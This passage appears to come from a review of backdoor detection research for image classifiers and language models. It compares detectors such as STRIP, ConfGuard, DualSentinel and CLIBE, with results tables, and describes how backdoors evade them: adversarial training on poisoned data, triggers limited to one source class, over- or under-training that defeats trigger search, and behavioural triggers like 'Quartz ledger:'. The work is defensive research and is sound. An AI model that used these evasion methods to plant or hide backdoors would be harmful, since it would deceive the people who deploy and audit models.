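Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE* (2025), measured dominance without disturbing the picture. They pass two pictures through the first part of a network, mix the resulting features and pass the mixture through the rest. The relative competition score of picture b against picture k is the smallest share of k's features that switches the prediction to k's class:

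RCS(b→k) = min β such that f((1 − β)v_b + βv_k) = y_k.

Here v_b and v_k are the features of the two pictures, f is the later part of the network and y_k is the class of picture k. A score of 0.65 means k's features must make up 65% of the mixture before the network predicts y_k.

Zhang and colleagues computed these scores on CIFAR-10 for 100 sets of ten pictures, one per class. For the backdoored networks, they replaced the target-class picture in each set with a triggered one. The same class had an average score of 0.52 in the clean network. A fixed patch effective on every class raised the score modestly to 0.65, as the dominance claim predicts. Contrary to that claim, the input-aware attack lowered the score to 0.17, meaning that another picture's features could overrule a triggered picture far more easily than a clean one.

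The result for the input-aware attack is hard to reconcile with STRIP's AUROCs of 0.852 in Xie and colleagues' test and 0.987 in Le and colleagues' test. If a small share of another picture's features can override the trigger, blending should make the network uncertain. But mixing features in the middle of a network differs from mixing pixels, and Zhang and colleagues report only one network per attack in this experiment. At the least, a trigger that dominates under one kind of disturbance may not dominate under another.

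They also used STRIP to judge whole models, in a much larger experiment with 200 clean models per dataset and 200 backdoored ones for each attack. They set its thresholds using known backdoored models, which a real defender wouldn't have, and aimed to flag fewer than 5% of clean models. The table shows the share of backdoored models STRIP detected. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the filter trigger changes a picture's colours like a photo filter.

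| Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, any source class | 99.3% | 97.9% | 16.2% | 96.6% |
| Patch, one source class | 25.4% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Blended, any source class | 0.5% | 94.8% | 9.8% | 97.7% |
| Blended, one source class | 14.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Filter, any source class | 95.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 96.2% |
| Filter, one source class | 12.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
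| Input-aware, one target class | 16.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A test that flagged 5% of all models at random would detect 5% of the backdoored ones, so many of these figures are no better than chance. The patch comparison on CIFAR-10 is unusually clear because the kind of trigger, the dataset and the network type stay the same. Restricting the trigger to one source class cut detection from 97.9% to 6.0%, which is strong evidence that STRIP depends on a trigger that works regardless of the rest of the picture.

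Qi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that purpose-built attacks can defeat defences that expect poisoned images to form a separate group in a network's internal features. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, two of these attacks also mostly evaded STRIP, which doesn't look for such groups. STRIP detected 97.3% of the models backdoored with one of the two attacks on CIFAR-10, but at most 3.5% in each of the seven other combinations of attack and dataset.

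### Adversarial training on poisoned data

An attacker can hide a backdoor through the choice of training method, even if the trigger is ordinary. Adversarial training is usually meant to stop small changes to a picture from fooling the network. Each step alters the training pictures slightly to increase the network's error, then teaches the network to classify them correctly. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2024), Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues found that earlier tests for backdoored models did much worse when an attacker had trained the model this way on poisoned data.

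The likely reason is clearest for Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that most images can be moved into with an unusually small patch. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes, so it can shrink the difference between the target class and the rest. It may also affect the margin search in MM-BD, because it tends to limit how quickly the logits change with the pixels. The trigger can still work if the network has learned to treat it as a genuine feature of the target class.

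Mirzaei and colleagues look for a sign of a backdoor that adversarial training should not remove. Adversarial training makes a network resist small changes to pictures like those in its training set, but the network can still be sensitive to changes in unfamiliar ones. The researchers argue that over-fitting the trigger distorts the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, creating "blind spots" where the network confidently assigns an unfamiliar input to a known class. As preliminary evidence, they added real triggers to unfamiliar inputs such as random noise. For every trigger they used, the backdoored network's highest class probability rose significantly compared with a clean network's.

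The defender doesn't have the trigger, so their test, TRODO, searches for blind spots.

1. It makes unfamiliar pictures by heavily distorting clean ones. If the defender has no clean pictures from the model's own task, it distorts pictures from TinyImageNet instead.
2. It records the highest class probability that the network gives each picture.
3. It changes the pixels by gradient ascent to raise this probability, within a fixed limit ε on the total change.
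4. It averages the increase over all the pictures.
5. It flags the model if the average is unusually large compared with the increases in a clean reference network.

The reference network also determines ε, the smallest change that raises its average probability on these pictures to 0.5. With ten classes, the probability should start at about 0.1 when a network cannot recognize a picture, so the typical increase in the reference network is 0.4. If the same change raises a suspect network's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the increase is 0.7.

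This tests the confidence claim on pictures outside the network's task. It should work best on pictures close to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 network, which has no fish class, a photograph of a fish is a better starting point than a handwritten digit because a smaller change can make it resemble the training pictures.

In tests that included eight attacks, TRODO's accuracy was 90.7% with a small set of clean images and 79.4% without any. It is a useful warning sign at those rates, but a defender couldn't rely on it alone to accept or reject a supplier.

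TRODO's assumption that a network starts with low confidence on unfamiliar pictures looks fragile. Networks are sometimes very confident about such pictures, and confidence that starts at 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, whether or not the network has a backdoor. TRODO also needs a clean reference network, but MM-BD does not.

Unusual training only sometimes hides a backdoor. Training aimed at under-represented groups hid one from STRIP, but differential privacy didn't hide one from MM-BD. The effect depends on which trace of the backdoor the detector measures, so knowing that a model is less over-fitted isn't enough to predict whether a test will work.

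### Number of classes, image size and class balance

Xie and colleagues repeated seven of their attacks on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. The results show that success on CIFAR-10 can be weak evidence of success on another dataset.

| Attack | STRIP (AUROC) | SCALE-UP (AUROC) | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.934 | 0.886 | 16.1% |
| Blended | 0.748 | 0.542 | 97.1% |
| Trojan patch | 0.765 | 0.340 | 98.3% |
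| Input-aware | 0.862 | 0.811 | 100.0% |
| WaNet | 0.416 | 0.341 | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned blend | 0.922 | 0.564 | 0.0% |
| TrojanNN | 0.887 | 0.904 | 14.8% |

For these seven attacks, SCALE-UP's average AUROC was 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on GTSRB. STRIP's was 0.78 and 0.79, so SCALE-UP was the better detector on CIFAR-10 but the worse one on GTSRB. SCALE-UP's AUROCs of about 0.34 mean that a clean sign usually kept its label more consistently than a triggered one when pixel values were multiplied. SCALE-UP also reduced the accuracy of a GTSRB model without a backdoor from 97.1% to 60.8%, so it must have flagged at least 36% of clean signs.

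The number of classes is an unlikely cause. More classes should help STRIP, since the entropy of a prediction can reach 5.43 bits with 43 classes and only 3.32 with ten, yet its average hardly changed. Traffic signs are simpler and more uniform than the photographs in CIFAR-10, so the networks may have over-fitted the clean signs, as Guo et al. and Hou et al. suspected in their own tests. If they are right, over-fitting still occurs, but it no longer distinguishes the trigger from ordinary features.

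The dataset mattered even more for pruning. After pruning, the attack success rate of BadNets was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 16.1% on GTSRB, and that of the fine-tuned blend fell from 95.8% to zero. The trigger type alone therefore can't determine whether a backdoor has its own dormant neurons. Xie and colleagues list their poisoning rates for CIFAR-10, but the rates on GTSRB may have differed, which could explain part of the gap.

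Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that image size matters for STRIP. It detected 97.9% of the patch models on CIFAR-10 but only 16.2% on ImageNette, which also has ten classes but larger images. ABS, a test that stimulates individual neurons and watches for abnormal effects, still detected 96.9% of the patch models on ImageNette. However, the two datasets were also used with different networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50), and CIFAR-10 has more than five times as many training images, so the drop can't be attributed to image size alone.

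At least one test still works on larger pictures. Xie and colleagues tested their own detector on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 against BadNets, a blended trigger and SRA. It did so on two convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small squares.

Unequal class sizes caused MM-BD to raise false alarms and made STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC worse at detection. A network can become highly confident about an over-represented class without a trigger, and it may be so unsure about rare classes that its confidence does not reliably indicate what is abnormal.

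### Triggers that nobody planted

A network trained only on clean data can also contain a pattern that works like a trigger. Xie and colleagues found such patterns in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. When added to other pictures, the patterns produced the chosen wrong answer 99.2% and 99.3% of the time, respectively. A pattern's dominance over a prediction therefore isn't enough on its own to show that an attacker has tampered with the model.

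These patterns also behaved like planted triggers when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 44.8%, while the pattern's success rate fell only to 95.3%. On GTSRB, clean accuracy fell from 96.8% to 41.0%, and the success rate fell to 83.0%. Their detector flagged pictures carrying the patterns with an AUROC of 0.923 on CIFAR-10 and 0.928 on GTSRB, somewhat below its average for planted triggers.

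Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is a feature like any other. A network trained on stamped digits learns that a square indicates "7" in the same way it learns that certain strokes do. Both features help it predict the training labels, and those labels don't show which one an attacker added. Without an assumption about how triggers differ from natural features, no method can separate the two. One such assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data.

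Suppose an attacker adds a small square to 50 pictures and labels them "dog", while 1,000 genuine dog photographs carry a kennel club's logo. Both marks predict the label. A search for the strongest feature finds the square first only if it affects the network more than the logo does. Otherwise, the search finds the logo first, and a defender who stops there deletes the 1,000 genuine photographs and keeps the 50 poisoned ones.

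This example would raise an alarm even without the attack, because every dataset has a strongest feature. The defender also needs a rule, drawn from other classes, other models or experience, for when a feature is too strong to be natural. MM-BD has the same problem with the very distinctive classes that Yang and colleagues described.

The strongest-feature assumption also explains why detectors can miss weak backdoors. An attacker who alters few pictures may produce a trigger that is reliable enough to use but no stronger than many natural features. Lowering the threshold to catch it would also flag more of those natural features. Better statistics can measure a feature's strength more accurately, but they can't distinguish a planted feature from an equally strong natural one.

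How serious a false alarm is depends on the defender's purpose. Flagging the logo is a mistake if the defender wants to know whether a supplier acted dishonestly. But if they want to know whether someone could fool the model by adding a small pattern, the logo is a real weakness, and the model needs repair whoever caused the weakness. A detector of triggered inputs would be right to flag a picture in which someone exploits such a pattern, but a whole-model test would be wrong to accuse the supplier because of it.

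### The settings used in 183 papers

Researchers have tested most defences on a narrow range of attacks and datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 181 papers on backdoor defences from nine major security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. They added STRIP and fine-pruning, which were published elsewhere but are among the three defences most often used for comparison. For each of the 183 papers, they recorded details including the datasets, networks, attacks, poisoning rates and assumptions about what the defender knows.

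Their main counts are:

- About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the full dataset with 1,000 classes.
- About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence.
- About 5% reported running time.
- Nine of the 183 measured how well the attacks they used were hidden.
- Most didn't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.

BadNets and blended triggers were the most common attacks, and none of the five most common was newer than 2021. Most papers used visible triggers and attacks that change the labels. The dominance claim has its best support for a fixed patch on all classes, so testing mainly such attacks will make the over-fitting premise look more general than it is.

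Some of the counts are less reliable than others. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that over 73% of defences are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion that 73% are evaluated only on these two. The first is more plausible, since they also found that most papers use three datasets. They write that researchers almost never test against attackers who know the defence, which doesn't fit their figure of 58%.

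They then ran 15 defences themselves (16 according to the abstract) on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with five attacks and four types of network. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing. They say BackdoorBench covers only 12 defences. Their tests included SCALE-UP but not STRIP or fine-pruning. The table gives SCALE-UP's results averaged over attacks and networks.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-100: ASR left | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR left | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
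|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.6% | 62.4% | 33.4% | 20.2% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 62.2% | 78.9% | 17.1% |
| 1% | 62.4% | 63.2% | 84.7% | 19.6% |
| 5% | 78.0% | 61.2% | 87.1% | 19.0% |
| 20% | 84.3% | 55.5% | 99.7% | 19.0% |

More attacks got past SCALE-UP as the poisoning rate rose, but the attacks themselves probably became more effective too. Abad and colleagues don't give the undefended ASR for each rate, so these figures are weak evidence against the idea that heavier poisoning makes a backdoor easier to detect. On CIFAR-100, their results have a simple average of about 74% undefended and about 68% with SCALE-UP. On that rough comparison, SCALE-UP stopped very little, whereas in Xie and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 it cut the average from 97.2% to 16.9%.

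SCALE-UP also lowered the accuracy of clean models. Without a defence, clean accuracy averaged about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. Even with no attack, SCALE-UP reduced it to 62.4% and 20.2%, presumably because it flagged so many clean pictures. The ImageNet figures may be unreliable, however. A model with 1,000 classes and no backdoor should assign about 0.1% of pictures to any particular class, so an ASR of 33.4% suggests that something went wrong in some of the runs.

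Xie and colleagues' detector also did badly. On CIFAR-100 it left an ASR of between 66.8% and 98.7%, depending on the poisoning rate, although Xie and colleagues had reported an average of 5.1% on CIFAR-10. Different settings may explain part of the gap, because Abad and colleagues used the defaults in each method's published code, while Xie and colleagues had chosen learning rates to suit each dataset and network. Defaults can understate how well a method can work, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check which settings would work best against it.

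Results also varied between runs of the same set-up. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment ten times on CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but for more than half of them the remaining ASR varied so widely that a single run could make a defence look either successful or useless. Xie and colleagues' averages over three runs reduce this problem but don't remove it.

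## Confidence tests on language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, but unlike a pixel value, which measures brightness, the number is only a label, and doubling it gives an unrelated word. A defender therefore can't blend two sentences or multiply one by 3, so STRIP-ViTA replaces words instead. Searching by gradient ascent, as MM-BD does, is also harder, because adjusting a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) may produce one that doesn't match any real token.

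Some language models are classifiers that choose from a few classes. A model that generates text assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to its answer and repeats. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the entropy at each step can reach 15.6 bits. The attacker's target may be a sentence, a command or a behavior, so the defender has no short list of classes whose margins they can compare.

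### Over-fitting and detection in text classifiers

If over-fitting makes backdoors detectable, a model that fits its poisoned data more closely should be easier to detect. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this on classifiers for film-review sentiment (SST-2) and hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. Most of the models were versions of RoBERTa-Base, a widely used pre-trained network.

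They trained the models at three intensities. Moderate training used typical settings, with a poisoning rate of 3%, and stopped once the attack success rate (ASR) reached 70%. Conservative training used a poisoning rate of 0.5%, half the learning rate and the same stopping rule. Aggressive training used a poisoning rate of 3% and five times the moderate learning rate, and ran for 200 epochs. The ASR reached 100% after aggressive training in five of the six combinations of task and trigger, compared with 74% to 91% after conservative training. Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% throughout.

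All three detectors judge a whole model. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible target label, they search for a string t that minimises

L = average over clean texts x of CrossEntropy(M(x ⊕ t), y_target),

where M is the model and x ⊕ t is the text with the string attached. They then judge the model by how well the string works. The third detector, Meta Classifier, summarises each layer's weights by their minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. Yan and colleagues trained it on 100 models with typical settings, half of them backdoored. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers.

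| Task and detector | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL, DBS | 57% | 90% | 43% |
| HSOL, PICCOLO | 40% | 62% | 53% |
| HSOL, Meta Classifier | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| SST-2, DBS | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| SST-2, PICCOLO | 0% | 2% | 31% |
| SST-2, Meta Classifier | 73% | 50% | 33% |

Stronger over-fitting usually made detection harder. Aggressive training lowered the detection rate in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector, and conservative training also lowered it in 12. Some exceptions were large, such as the word trigger on SST-2, where aggressive training raised PICCOLO's detection rate from 5% to 93%. Judging by the percentages, each combination probably had only 15 to 20 models, so small differences mean little. However, Meta Classifier's detection rate on HSOL fell from 100% to 0% with all three triggers.

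The pattern was similar on a larger model, Llama 3.2 1B. Meta Classifier detected 17% of backdoored models after conservative training, 77% after moderate training and 7% after aggressive training.

Yan and colleagues explain the failures by looking at the loss L around the true trigger. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked and similar strings had almost no effect, so the gradient could not guide the search. After conservative training, the gradient still led towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector that found the trigger might have rejected it. The 5.0 is puzzling because in a two-class model the loss is below 0.69 on every text where the trigger works, and the trigger worked on at least 74% of them. Meta Classifier failed because aggressive training had changed the weights so much that the models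 no longer resembled the backdoored ones it was trained on.

These results are consistent with the confidence claim. The aggressively trained models were probably extremely confident about triggered texts, but PICCOLO and DBS had to find the trigger before they could measure that confidence. A test that examines inputs as they arrive doesn't need to find the trigger first, and Yan and colleagues suggest such monitoring could be more reliable.

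### Runs of near-certain tokens

ConfGuard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors a model's answer as the model writes it. The method is based on the model seeing the attacker's text far more often in training than any clean example. If 10% of 10,000 training examples have the same target text and training lasts three epochs, the model sees that text 3,000 times but each clean example only three times. *ConfGuard* cites earlier work in which a language model readily reproduced a text that had occurred 359 times in its training data. A backdoored model should therefore be nearly certain of each token as it writes the target, while an ordinary answer has points where several continuations are plausible.

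Frequency alone can't separate the attacker's text from common clean phrases. In two of the three datasets, every clean answer begins "The answer is", so that phrase appears nine times as often as the attacker's text. The length of the passage the model is certain about also matters.

At each step, ConfGuard looks only at the probability of the most likely token. If it is above 0.99, the test adds one to a count, and otherwise it resets the count to zero. When the count exceeds 10, it stops the answer and flags the input. Here is an invented example with a limit of 3 instead of 10:

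| Clean answer | Top probability | Count | Triggered answer | Top probability | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.81 | 0 | Visit | 0.72 | 0 |
| capital | 0.995 | 1 | this | 0.996 | 1 |
| of | 0.999 | 2 | site | 0.999 | 2 |
| Peru | 0.998 | 3 | for | 0.999 | 3 |
| is | 0.97 | 0 | more | 0.998 | 4 (flagged) |
| Lima | 0.94 | 0 | | | |

The clean answer also contains three near-certain tokens in a row, but "is" breaks the run. A clean answer that quotes a famous text might have no such break.

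Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers. SIQA and CQA are sets of multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat is a set of conversations. The table gives the average false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR) when the target text was a command to download and run a script. The FAR covers only triggered inputs whose answer contained the whole target.

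| Model | SIQA: FAR | SIQA: FRR | UltraChat: FAR | UltraChat: FRR | CQA: FAR | CQA: FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.2% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 18.6% |

ConfGuard missed very little. Its false positives matter more than the paper suggests in calling them negligible in most cases, because the test runs on every answer. If one input in 1,000 contained a trigger, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real at Llama's error rates on UltraChat. With a web link as the target, the false rejection rate (FRR) for one Qwen model on CQA was 60.1%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on CQA or similar questions. IBD-PSC may have the same problem with traffic signs.

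Requiring every token to be near certain lowers the FRR. Testing the probability of the whole window instead, which lets very certain tokens compensate for a less certain one, raised the average FRR for Llama from 1.7% to 5.2% on SIQA and from 5.3% to 11.3% on UltraChat.

The best length limit was about 14 on SIQA and UltraChat but 9 on CQA. Detection on CQA also depended on the poisoning rate, approaching 100% only when the rate was 15%. The test increased the time per answer only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds and used no extra memory. CleanGen, which compares the model with a second one, took 13.12 seconds.

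### Low entropy and a second prompt

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DualSentinel*, use entropy instead of the top probability. At each step, they take the 20 most likely tokens, rescale their probabilities so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy. Their test looks for an "entropy lull", in which two conditions hold for six steps in a row, or until the answer ends if that comes sooner:

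- The mean entropy of the last five tokens is at most 0.01.
- That mean is within one standard deviation of the mean at the previous step.

Six overlapping windows of five tokens cover ten tokens, so a lull is almost as long as the run that ConfGuard tests for. The entropy limit is stricter, however, because one token must have a probability of about 99.9% for the entropy to be 0.01.

A lull only makes the input suspicious, because a model can also be this certain about an idiom or a well-known fact. DualSentinel then runs the model again with an added instruction, placed before the prompt, to rephrase the prompt creatively. If the prompt is clean, the model should write something new and the lull should disappear. A trigger would still be in the prompt, so the model should produce the attacker's text again. DualSentinel flags the input only if there is a lull in both runs. Most clean inputs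 need only the ordinary run, and the second run stops as soon as a lull appears.

Pang and colleagues compared this with ConfGuard and an adapted version of STRIP, which alters the prompt and checks whether the answer stays similar. The next table shows the FRR on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, averaged over four types of trigger.

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP, adapted | 70.7% | 55.0% |
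| ConfGuard | 34.1% | 20.0% |
| DualSentinel | 10.4% | 7.0% |

ConfGuard caught every triggered input in these tests, and DualSentinel missed at most about one in 900. But ConfGuard's FRR was several times higher than on UltraChat in its own paper, with the same settings. The earlier tests stopped answers at 50 tokens, and a clean model is more likely to produce eleven near-certain tokens in a row in a longer answer. The second prompt clearly helps, but an FRR of 7% to 10% is far above the near-zero rate that Pang and colleagues report in their abstract.

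The STRIP result is a problem for the dominance claim. A capable language model gives much the same answer when a few words of the question change, so a stable answer is weak evidence of a trigger.

Pang and colleagues also found entropy lulls in models that had not been trained on poisoned data, when the prompt contained malicious instructions to output a particular text. Low entropy therefore indicates that something has fixed the answer in advance, but this could be a backdoor, an instruction or a memorized quotation, so it can't show that the model has over-fitted a trigger.

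A defender can also look for a target text before anyone uses the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, describes a scanner called BAIT that won the programme's two rounds on large language models. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts, as if it were the first token of the target, and checks how the model continues. If the token does begin the target, each token that follows should have a high average probability across the prompts. For example, if "Visit" is followed by "this site for more information" after questions about cooking, history and mathematics, that is a sign of a possible backdoor. BAIT uses entropy to discard unpromising sequences early. With too few prompts, a target token may not rank first, and the scanner can then miss the backdoor.

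### Backdoors without a fixed text

ConfGuard, DualSentinel and BAIT all look for a fixed target text, and the first two papers tested only such targets. But a trigger can also change how a model behaves. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly unless a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. With the phrase, the models gave whatever answer the user had suggested, such as Quito for the capital of Peru.

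The argument behind ConfGuard doesn't cover this backdoor. The attacker's examples contain many different wrong answers, so no single wrong answer occurs thousands of times. The trigger changes only which city the model names, and the other words are the same as in an honest answer. A test that counts near-certain tokens would probably give similar results for both answers. The model might still give the city an unusually high probability, but one token is too short a run for ConfGuard to detect.

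Some evidence suggests that other traces survive. *STAR* (2026) looks for harmful chains of reasoning by comparing a chain's probability with and without the prompt. Suppose an ordinary chain has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ with the prompt and 10⁻¹⁴ without it, and a suspicious one has 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³⁰. Both are equally probable given their prompts, but the prompt raises the probability by a factor of 10⁴ for the ordinary chain and 10²⁰ for the suspicious one. This comparison doesn't need a fixed text. However, the attacks in *STAR* change the input without training the model, so they can't show whether a trained backdoor leaves the same trace.

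The better evidence that a trained behaviour leaves a trace comes from tests that examine the weights.

### Disturbing the weights and reading them

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests text classifiers for backdoors whose trigger is a style, a sentence structure or another property with no fixed words. Searching for a trigger string is unlikely to find these backdoors, so the test changes the model instead.

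1. For each pair of a source and a target label, the defender collects texts that the model confidently gives the source label.
2. CLIBE adjusts the weights in the model's attention layers until the model gives a few of these texts the target label.
3. It runs the altered model on the remaining texts and records the differences between logits.
4. It computes the entropy of the distribution of these differences, and flags the model if the entropy is below a threshold.

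Zeng and colleagues expect backdoor neurons to be dormant on clean text, in line with the separate-neurons claim. A change to the weights can activate these neurons, which then push every text towards the target label. In a clean model, a change that works for a few texts should carry over less well to others. The entropy of the differences measures how similarly the model treats different inputs, unlike STRIP's entropy. It is zero if the differences for 20 texts all fall into the same narrow range, and 2.32 bits if they are spread evenly over five ranges.

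Across three attacks and four tasks, CLIBE had an average AUROC above 0.95 and an F1 score above 0.90. Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found one that probably had a backdoor. They extended the test to models that write toxic text when triggered, which is direct evidence that a backdoor can be detected without a fixed output. As with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the results don't show that the backdoor neurons are dormant, because neurons active on clean inputs could respond to the change in weights in the same way.

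Khilar's test doesn't run the suspect model at all. It asks how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model, which someone fine-tuned from the same base model. Let x(k) be the input that token k produces at that matrix, measured in the base model. The raw score is

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

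This score alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model changes its response to some tokens much more than others, whatever the task. Khilar therefore computes the same score for pairs of clean models and standardises each token separately:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation over the clean pairs. Suppose one token has a raw score of 5.0, with a clean mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a raw score of 2.0, with a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first has the higher raw score, but its z is only 1, while the second token's is 10.

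The test ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and returns the top one, leaving out punctuation and short fragments. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". For all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two types of model, the top token was part of the trigger phrase, even though the backdoors had no fixed output. The test failed against some attacks designed to evade it.

CLIBE needs a collection of related texts and must run and alter the suspect model. Khilar's test needs the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, but it recovers a word from the trigger as well as flagging the model. Neither test necessarily finds the cause of the backdoor. When Khilar reset every weight the test uses to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The evidence is also limited to one artificial task, a poisoning rate of 12.5% and models with at most half a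 billion parameters.

### Thresholds and training recipes

Khilar flags a model as backdoored if its highest z exceeds the highest z among clean models not used in the standardisation. At first, this test flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones, but all the clean models had the same training recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the test wrongly flagged both.

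Gentler training probably produced a higher score because the test compares the suspect with a fine-tuned reference, so a model that has changed too little also looks abnormal. Suppose the usual recipe changes the response to some token by 9, 10 or 11 units, and the reference's response changed by 10. A clean model trained this way then differs from the reference by at most 1 unit. If a quarter of the learning rate produces about a quarter of the change, the response changes by only 2.5 units and differs from the reference by 7.5.

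Khilar corrected this by rescaling every model's changes to a typical size before comparing them. In the example, 2.5 becomes 10 and the difference disappears. The corrected test still detected every backdoored model and flagged none of the six clean ones, where the original had flagged two. With only six clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 39%. Rescaling corrects only the size of the changes. Different training data or a different optimiser could alter their direction, and the threshold might then fail again.

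A threshold fitted to clean models assumes that the suspect model was trained in a similar way, which the defender usually can't check. Adding backdoored models to the fitting set doesn't remove the problem, since Meta Classifier was trained on both kinds and still missed every aggressively trained backdoor on HSOL. *HalluProbe* (2026), a test for models that describe pictures, collects words for things that aren't in the picture and measures how far the most common word leads the second. Its threshold is chosen using a known backdoored model, so a model that has learned its trigger less firmly could score below it.

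MM-BD partly avoids this by comparing a model's classes with one another. Khilar's standard scores can't compare tokens in the same way, because ordinary fine-tuning affects some tokens far more than others, and the defender needs clean models to know which. Varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and the data when training those models would give a more realistic threshold, but it would also widen the range of clean scores, making a weak backdoor harder to detect.
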